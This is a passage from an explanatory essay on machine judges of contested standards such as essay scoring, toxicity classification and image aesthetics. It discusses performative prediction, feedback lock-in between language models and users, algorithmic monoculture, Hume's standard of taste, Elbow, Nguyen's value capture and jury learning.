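The gap model assumes the machine doesn't change, but Cambium refits the Texas scoring engine every season and AI companies retrain their systems constantly. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory of what happens under such retraining. It calls a prediction performative if decisions based on the prediction change the outcome it was meant to predict. An essay score would be performative if students wrote differently because of it.

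Their central idea is performative stability, which means that refitting a model to the data it helped produce gives the same model back. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the model influences the data weakly enough. The engine then suits the essays that students write for it, and its accuracy figures look good. But no one can tell from those figures whether the engine learned to recognise good writing or the students learned to write for the engine.

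*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that the theory assumes people respond smoothly to changes in the model, instead of modelling what each person stands to gain. This assumption suits a slow change in taste better than it suits a coaching school that switches a whole class to memorised text.

When the model's influence is strong, it is less obvious why retraining should settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that at least a small part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model. The essay example illustrates why this part matters. Suppose that people left to themselves would give the essay a 5, but now take nine-tenths of their opinion from the machine, which gives it a 3. Their score is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2.

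If the machine never changes, people stay at 3.2. If programmers refit it to people's scores after every round, the machine moves to 3.2, people move to 3.38, and so on. The machine's distance from 5 shrinks by a tenth each round, so it halves in about 6.6 rounds, as in the gap model, but here the machine moves towards the people. The machine eventually comes to match even a weak independent opinion, as long as people still hold that opinion and the machine keeps learning from it.

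If the old machine supplies the labels for the new one, the independent tenth disappears and the score stays at 3. A survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a related proof that retraining generative models on their own output converges if the share of generated data in the mix is small enough.

Hardt's example of a stable part is an item's intrinsic quality. When a standard is contested, people don't agree on any such quality, so retraining could recover at most the mixture of tastes that the raters would have had without the machine.

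### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models and their users form a loop that could end with everyone holding the same false beliefs. A model learns beliefs from people, repeats them to people, and later learns them again from people who are now more confident in them.

Their formal model has one AI and $N-1$ people, all estimating an unknown number. Each person makes private, imperfect observations and also consults the AI, which pools what everybody believes. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence. But it already contains their own opinions, so they count these twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on. If $\lambda_1$ is how much the AI trusts each person and $\lambda_2$ is how much each person trusts the AI, the group fails to find the true value when

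$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

A trust of 1 means considering the other's belief as reliable as one's own. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough to meet the condition. The condition seems almost certain to hold for a chatbot with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to put less trust in each opinion as the group gets larger. The result also depends on users not realising that the AI has learned from people like them.

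Only part of the argument applies to contested standards, because an essay or a photograph has no true score that the group could get wrong. The argument still suggests how a group could become sure of one standard without anyone finding a new reason for it.

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions and was played by the same model. In every simulation, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion.

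On one topic, the agents' average view started close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at around 0.9. An authority that only averaged their views would have drawn them towards the middle, so something in the language model must have pushed them higher. It was perhaps a tendency to favour popular views, for which Qiu and colleagues cite evidence. People might respond differently, especially if they came across new facts between rounds, which the simulated agents did not.

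The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree, and measured how widely the concepts in people's messages were spread across the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

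Over the year, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data, as would be expected if new versions feed users' beliefs back to them. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of a version change was negative on all six measures of diversity, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

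Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden turn on the day of an update suggests the update may have caused it. But Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. The conversations also record what people typed into a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. If a new version is better at writing political essays, people may ask for more of them without changing their politics. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies are well placed to run.

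### One judge for everybody

A shared judge could also reduce variety without changing anyone's mind. Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that this can lower the average quality of decisions across a market, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate on each decision. Everyone who uses the algorithm overlooks the same good candidates, some of whom a different judge might have picked.

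In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find unconvincing the more familiar worry that, if firms share an algorithm, a person rejected by one will be rejected by all. If there are three applicants and two jobs, one person will be left without a job however many algorithms the firms use. If nothing is known about the algorithms, each applicant's chance of being that person is one in three, whether the firms share one algorithm or use several. A single algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine.

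This reply works for hiring because the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, a person would be more likely to find work when firms used different algorithms. Many machine judges use this kind of threshold, since nobody limits how many comments may stay up or essays may pass.

Suppose somebody posts a harmless comment on five websites, each of which wrongly removes one harmless comment in ten. If all five use the same program and threshold, the comment has a 10% chance of being removed from all of them. If they use programs whose errors are independent, the chance is 1 in 100,000. The total number of wrongful removals is the same on average, but a shared program removes the same comments on every site, and probably affects the same people repeatedly. Buying from different suppliers may not help much, because their programs may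 have learned from the same labels, as Detoxify learned from Jigsaw's.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. Several algorithms can correct each other's mistakes and are more likely to give an unfamiliar kind of candidate a chance. Combining them into one large algorithm could in theory keep these benefits, but it is unclear whether that is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market, but does not settle whether the same holds in other models.

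These arguments depend on some candidates really being better, so that pooling opinions gets closer to the truth. Where the standard is contested, pooling only produces another average, like the one that gave the calm lake and the blurred dancer the same score. A better reason to have several judges is that people with minority tastes may find one that scores as they would.

### Which standards are locked in

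Most of the seven standards don't fit the definition of lock-in well, because they would be easy to change. A website can rewrite its LLM judge's policy in an afternoon. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o within days, and Texas changed a scoring rule for short answers without waiting for appeals. When such a standard survives, it is probably because the people in charge of it are content with it or feel no pressure to act.

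Change is slower in Australia because the federal, state and territory ministers must agree on new guidelines. This political obstacle is deliberate, since it stops one government from rewriting the standard alone. The technical work seems modest, since the games tool quickly began applying the stricter gambling rules.

Perspective is the clearest case of lock-in because so many other systems came to depend on it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers kept using it after they knew its faults. Some may have kept using it for its merits, but the need to compare new scores with earlier ones was a separate reason to do so.

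Lock-in did not prevent the program's closure, because only its users, not its owner, depended on it. Its standard will persist in the datasets it labelled, the training data it filtered, and classifiers such as Detoxify. A similar dependence could form on OpenAI's moderation service. Hartmann and colleagues note that this service is also free, uses 13 fixed categories, and has a model that may change while its name stays the same.

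The LAION predictor is partly locked in. A developer who is filtering a new dataset can easily use another model, and some do. Replacing the predictor in VBench, a test for video generators, is harder because new scores would not be comparable with old ones. Removing its influence from a generator already trained on images it filtered would require retraining on different images. So the predictor can keep its influence even if nobody at LAION defends it.

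Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 preference pairs to close most of the gap between two base models' values, which is one rough measure of how hard it is to change a reward model. A large AI company can collect that many, but a small developer who builds on somebody else's model may not be able to.

None of the seven cases is value lock-in. In every case, rival standards exist, some people want them, and someone has the power to adopt them. Qiu and colleagues come closest to studying value lock-in, since their formal definition requires a belief to become irreversibly entrenched. But in WildChat they measured only a loss of diversity, which they describe as a weaker condition, and they did not find it consistently.

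A machine judge would come closer to value lock-in if it also shaped the people who might object to it. In the essay example, the independent tenth of people's opinion would shrink to zero, so refitting the machine to their scores would change nothing.

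## When fixing a contested standard is justified

Being able to change a standard doesn't make it right to impose one. A website that rewrites its comment policy every month still holds this month's comments to a single policy, even though some users disagree with it about what is rude. People argued about whether that is fair long before machine judges existed, and some of the best arguments come from philosophers and teachers of writing.

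### The case for one standard

Two students who hand in the same essay should get the same score. They often won't if readers follow their own tastes, as the 1961 study of 53 readers showed. But equal treatment only requires that people competing for the same thing be judged by the same standard at the same time. It doesn't determine which standard to use, or give a reason to keep that standard after the competition ends. A rule can also give identical essays the same score and still be unfair to a group, for example by always marking down a dialect.

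The need to compare results over time is a better reason to keep a standard for years. A state that wants to know whether its pupils write better than they did five years ago has to score both groups by the same rubric. But it could grade everyone by a new rubric and score a small sample by the old one to follow the trend.

People can also argue with a rule they can read. A Texas teacher who thinks the state undervalues fluent writing can point to the line in the rubric responsible, but couldn't do so if scorers relied on their private tastes. This is a reason to publish a standard in plain words as well as fix it. Anyone can download the weights of the LAION predictor, but they are hard to argue with because they are 768 numbers that nobody can read as a view about beauty.

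Finally, human judges are inconsistent. *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* (Gaudeau, 2025) cites research in which fatigue and bias made teachers' marking uneven. Fatigue doesn't affect a machine, but averaging its scores won't remove a consistent error. If ten readers are each off by a point in a random direction, the average of a pupil's ten scores will typically be off by about 0.3. If a machine consistently undervalues the pupil's style by a point, its average score will still be off by a point.

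### Elbow's reply to Inoue

Students in Asao Inoue's college writing class spent 15 weeks working out what makes writing good. They used their criteria to assess and even grade each other's essays, so nobody depended on the teacher's taste. But they had to agree on one rubric. Elbow (2006), in *Do we need a single standard of value for institutional assessment?*, admires the class but objects to that requirement.

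One of Inoue's students, Elizabeth, had trouble grading "a great paper that just did not fit our criteria". Peter Elbow thinks the class should have reopened its criteria then. Readers work out criteria from writing they admire, and when they admire something that breaks the criteria, either the criteria or their admiration may need to change. Aristotle described the plays that had won contests in Athens, and later critics turned his descriptions into rules for new plays. Training a machine on old scores and never retraining it has much the same effect.

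Elbow also argues that to communicate, people need to agree roughly on conventions such as what words mean, but they don't need to agree on which essays are good, and mostly they don't. He takes the effort testing agencies put into training their readers as evidence that readers agree little without training. Ed White, who commented on a draft, replied that readers agree much more once the genre, purpose and audience are fixed. Elbow accepts this for narrow tasks, such as summarising a meeting, though he says people sometimes disagree even about those.

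Elbow argues that grades based on a single standard are unfair, in response to the objection that grades can't be fair without one. One number can't represent several qualities that graders weigh differently, and it usually comes from one person with no second opinion. A B− may also reflect late homework as much as weak writing. An alternative therefore only has to be as fair as single-standard grades.

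His own alternative is a contract, which he had used in first-year classes for at least a dozen years. It guarantees a B to students who attend, meet deadlines, revise substantially and complete the other set tasks, whatever he thinks of their writing. He calls it "galling" that higher grades still depend on his judgement of quality. He suggests that the class could vote on these instead, though he has not tried it. Students would each use their own criteria, and work that 60%, 70% or 80% of the class judged exceptionally excellent would get a B+, A− or A.

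The contract is itself a single standard that Elbow announces in advance and applies to everyone. It avoids the dispute about good writing by grading effort, which is easier to agree on. So Elbow shows that an institution can sometimes replace a contested standard with a less contested one, but not that it can do without a common standard. A university that relies on a test to learn how well a stranger writes can't use his solution. The vote would also penalize divisive work, since a portfolio that 55% of the class loved and the rest hated would miss even the B+.

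### Hume's true judges

Elbow observes that few people now argue for an objective standard of good writing. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume looked for something close to one. He wanted a rule that could reconcile people's different feelings about art, or at least a decision that confirmed one feeling and condemned another. His opening remark, which applies to most rubrics, is that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but critics turn out to mean different things by those words when they discuss particular works.

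Hume agrees with the sceptics that beauty is not a quality in things themselves, but he thinks nobody really believes that all tastes are equal. He says that ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, alongside Milton would be like claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

Hume argues that works of art have real qualities that tend to please people, and that many readers miss them. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

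A true judge needs good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. Another test is whether admiration for a work lasts. Fashion or authority may make a bad poet popular for a while, but Homer was admired in Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later.

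Critics have called Hume's appeal to good judges circular, since we might recognise good judges only by their liking for good works. Hume replies that whether someone has practice or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, even if people argue about the answer. This reply works better for practice than for delicacy. In Hume's story about wine tasters, emptying the barrel proves them right, but a poem allows no such check, so he tests a critic's delicacy against works that have pleased many nations and ages. Much of his argument therefore depends on the test of time.

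Hume's old vocabulary invites conflicting readings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* notes, but he is clear about the limits of his standard. People, ages and countries can differ in temperament without being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some readers insist on correctness, while others forgive twenty faults for one moving passage. He writes of such preferences that "there is no standard, by which they can be decided". The essay readers of 1961 who cared most about mechanics and those who cared most about flavour seem to differ in this way.

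He is less tolerant about morals, and counts a poem's describing vicious conduct without disapproval as a real flaw, whatever the customs of the poet's time. His account of blameless differences is therefore little help with age ratings or offensive comments, where people disagree about decency.

### A model of past verdicts as a true judge

A machine trained on past verdicts would do well on practice and comparison, because it can process more works than a critic could read in a lifetime. Hume's good sense includes following an argument and seeing what a work is for, which E-rater couldn't do but current language models often can. Delicacy could be tested by hiding a small contradiction in a text, much as in the wine story. Opus 5.5 might well pass, since it found many real weaknesses in conference papers.

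Freedom from prejudice is harder to achieve. Hume expects a critic to judge a work from the position of its intended audience, and Perspective had no information about the audience. A model also copies the prejudices of its raters, and few developers have chosen raters by criteria like Hume's. The image judge HPSv3 came closest because its raters were tested against professional artists, but its filter for strong agreement would also remove the differences in taste that Hume considered blameless.

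The test of time is the greatest obstacle, because it depends on later readers overruling earlier ones, and a model has only the verdicts given before its training ended. Hume thought it absurd to rank Ogilby with Milton, or John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison. Few people would now find it absurd to prefer *The Pilgrim's Progress* to Addison's essays, but a model trained on the critics of 1757 would have gone on ranking Bunyan lower. Elbow mentions Robert Frost and Raymond Chandler as later writers whom critics once dismissed.

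Such a model could still predict what Hume's judges would say, which would be useful to an editor with ten thousand manuscripts. But if every editor relied on it, the works it rejected would never reach the readers who might prove it wrong.

### Value capture

Those later readers also need tastes that the machine hasn't shaped. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can lose this independence through value capture. Someone whose values are subtle or still forming encounters a simpler version of them, often a number from an institution, and "the simplified version takes over", as Nguyen is quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

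Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on holiday who wouldn't go to the opera because it would add too few steps to their Fitbits. His main example is the *US News* ranking of American law schools. Before the ranking existed, some schools concentrated on research, some on corporate law and some on serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about what they wanted. Afterwards, according to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, most applicants simply wanted the highest-ranked school. Rothfeld (2026), in *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score*, a review of Nguyen's book *The Score*, quotes his account of how schools changed too, encouraging unlikely applicants so that they could reject more people and rise in the ranking.

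Nguyen distinguishes capture from responding to incentives. GRE candidates who memorise stock passages want a high score, but they needn't think the passages are good writing. A teacher would be captured if a low score from the machine made a plain essay seem worse to them. In a subtler form of capture, people describe their values as before but use the number to judge whether they have succeeded. For example, a school might keep praising originality while using a scoring engine to decide which lessons work.

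Nguyen accepts that everyone gets values from other people, but he argues that people live better when they can adjust those values in the light of experience. As a climber, he was miserable when he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, and he began to enjoy climbing when he aimed for elegant movement instead. An institution's measure is hard to adjust in this way because it has to mean the same thing everywhere. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so its area depended on the soil and the weather, and only local people could judge it. A distant official can manage acres far more easily, but an acre may be fertile or barren.

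One objection to Nguyen is that people often choose to be captured by a measure, and many buy a Fitbit for that reason. He replies that consent doesn't make the measure fit them any better. Another objection is that institutions should find better measures. He answers that any measure that works across a large institution has to leave out local detail. LLM judges weaken this answer a little, because a school can easily give one a different rubric for each class, though it then can't compare the classes' scores.

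*The Value of Value Capture* (Ridge 2021) argues that an oversimplified value can make a life go better. Someone at risk of alcoholism might ideally drink in moderation, but although each drink carries a tiny risk and seems worth it, the risks add up to a disaster. It is then useful for that person to believe, falsely, that one must never drink, and an app that counts sober days can help maintain the belief. Ridge otherwise shares Nguyen's caution. Examiners face a similar problem, because each exception for an unusual essay may do no harm, but routine exceptions would leave no common standard. However, examiners can follow a rubric strictly without believing that it captures good writing.

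It is also hard to tell how common capture is. Law school applicants know that employers care about rankings, so some of them may only be responding to incentives. Nguyen's better evidence is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators warned that it was a gross simplification and attached no rewards to it, yet governments came to care deeply about their rank.

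Nguyen recommends "value federalism", in which people share some values on a large scale and keep others local or personal. Vaccination campaigns need common targets, but people gain little from sharing one standard for music.

A good way to decide when to fix a contested standard is to ask what people gain from sharing it. A national age rating helps parents who can't play every game first, and applicants for the same university place need a common test. Nobody needed the world's image generators to share one standard of beauty, so the LAION predictor's wide influence is harder to justify, even though a free filter was useful to each developer.

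### Participation and measurement

Even when a common standard is worth having, the people it affects can object that others settled the dispute for them. Letting them help set the standard is the natural remedy, but Nguyen warns that it won't prevent simplification. He once set shared goals with other humanities staff at his university. In his lightly fictionalised account, they agreed to aim for 5% more posts and a 20% rise in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to include creativity, but nobody could track it over the years.

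Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, raises a different objection, which is that a real quantity may not leave room for designers to fit its measure to the values of the people affected. Designers of a measure often face choices that have moral consequences and that the evidence doesn't settle, such as whether to assign a product's carbon emissions to the country that made it or the one that used it. Many philosophers think a measure is legitimate if such choices match the values of the people affected. To achieve that match, designers might run a poll or invite those people to help write the questions.

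An early earthquake scale, for example, sorted earthquakes into ten levels by signs such as "general panic". Scientists often designed such scales with people in danger zones. The scales were useful for mapping risk, but there was no reason to think the steps between levels were equal, so subtracting one level from another was meaningless. To measure an earthquake's size as a true quantity, seismologists had to set aside what the public cared about.

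Essay scores have more in common with the ten-level scale. Averages and quadratic weighted kappa treat the steps between scores as equal, but nothing in a rubric shows that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. If quality isn't a true quantity, public involvement can't spoil its measurement, so Ohnesorge's objection is weak here. Consulting parents makes a school board's decision fairer, but it doesn't turn the rubric into a measurement, and the board should present the scores as the result of a decision.

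### Jury learning and models of individual raters

Machine judges usually learn one label per item, which hides the raters who disagreed. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which a toxicity classifier's performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) when the test properly counted minority groups' labels.

Their system predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment, much as a film service predicts what each customer will enjoy. The user then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws raters who fit that description, predicts their verdicts, repeats this with other draws and reports a typical result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision.

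An invented comment shows how much the seats can matter. Suppose 75% of one group and 25% of another find it toxic:

| Seats for the first group, out of 12 | Expected share who call it toxic |
|---|---|
| 3 | 38% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 7 | 54% |
| 9 | 63% |

Moving two seats, from five to seven, changes the majority.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the dataset's own raters, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The new system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. That comparison favors the new system, because a standard model gives one answer for everybody and can't match people who disagree. The new system also did better at predicting the average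 rating, which is a fair comparison, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41.

No jury can be more than 100% non-binary, so the figure of 31.5 means that non-binary people were at most about 3% of the original raters, and probably far fewer. Predictions for a group that small may depend heavily on a few people.

Someone must also choose the jury, and in this trial the moderators did, not the people who wrote or read the comments. Gordon and colleagues say their method helps when a well-intentioned actor uses it, but a platform could as easily pick jurors who tolerate abuse. The method's advantage is that it makes the platform choose explicitly, so users can object if the platform publishes the jury.

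The basic method is also supported by a study by Davani and colleagues, described by Gaudeau, in which a model that learned raters' labels separately detected hate speech and emotions better than one trained on combined labels. Nobody has to choose a jury when a model is for personal use, as with the image models that predict one user's ratings. But if a shared forum removed a comment for one member and kept it for another, each would see a different forum.

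### Scores that report disagreement and adjustable weights

A score can also show how far raters agreed. Gaudeau proposes this for essays, using the spread of the raters' marks to calculate confidence in the score. A teacher would then know to reread an essay marked 1, 3 and 5 but not one marked 3, 3 and 3. The proposal has no results yet. Many essay datasets have only two raters per essay, and two marks can't show whether a gap came from fatigue or from a different view of writing. A pass mark would still turn the uncertain average of 3 into a pass or a fail.

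Elbow suggests replacing the single grade with a grid. A transcript would show marks from 1 to 4 for ideas, organisation, clarity, mechanics and diligence, and each employer or university would decide how much weight to give each mark. The experiments on reweighting LLM judges suggest that software could apply those weights. But the criteria in the grid would still be fixed, and students wouldn't know which weights to prepare for. If every university used its own weights, applicants would no longer face one standard. The marks may also be less independent than they look, as they were with some LLM judges.

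### Dated versions, expiry dates and human review

An institution that fixes one standard can make it easier to revise. Dated versions would help, as the trouble with Perspective's unannounced updates suggests, but revision still makes old and new scores harder to compare. Suppose a state scores 2,000 essays under both its old and new rubrics, and the new scores are 0.4 points higher on average. Officials can subtract 0.4 from this year's state average to compare it with last year's. They can't adjust one pupil's score this way, because a fluent essay with few ideas might gain three points under the new rubric while a rough but thoughtful one loses two.

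An expiry date would prevent a standard from staying in force through neglect. The standard would lapse after, say, five years unless somebody collected new judgements from people and decided to renew it. This would catch cases where public opinion has changed but the machine still applies the old standard. If the interval were too short, schools would never have a trend to study, and officials might come to renew the standard as a formality.

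Human review is only as useful as the reviewer's powers allow. Readers on appeal in Texas must apply the same rubric as the engine, whereas the Australian Board can replace a tool's rating with its own judgement, within the official guidelines. Elbow used a more open procedure when he ran a university writing programme. He asked all the readers to find reasons to pass each sample borderline portfolio, then reasons to fail it, and only then to hold a non-binding vote. He reports that they noticed merits they had missed, but he gives no measurements.

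If reviewers may depart from the rules, the judgment of an essay again depends on who happens to read it. An institution can limit this by treating a persuasive exception as a reason to change the rule for everybody, as Texas did when it accepted "ferst" for "first". Inoue's class would have had to vote again on the rubric after Elizabeth found a great paper that couldn't be rewarded under it.
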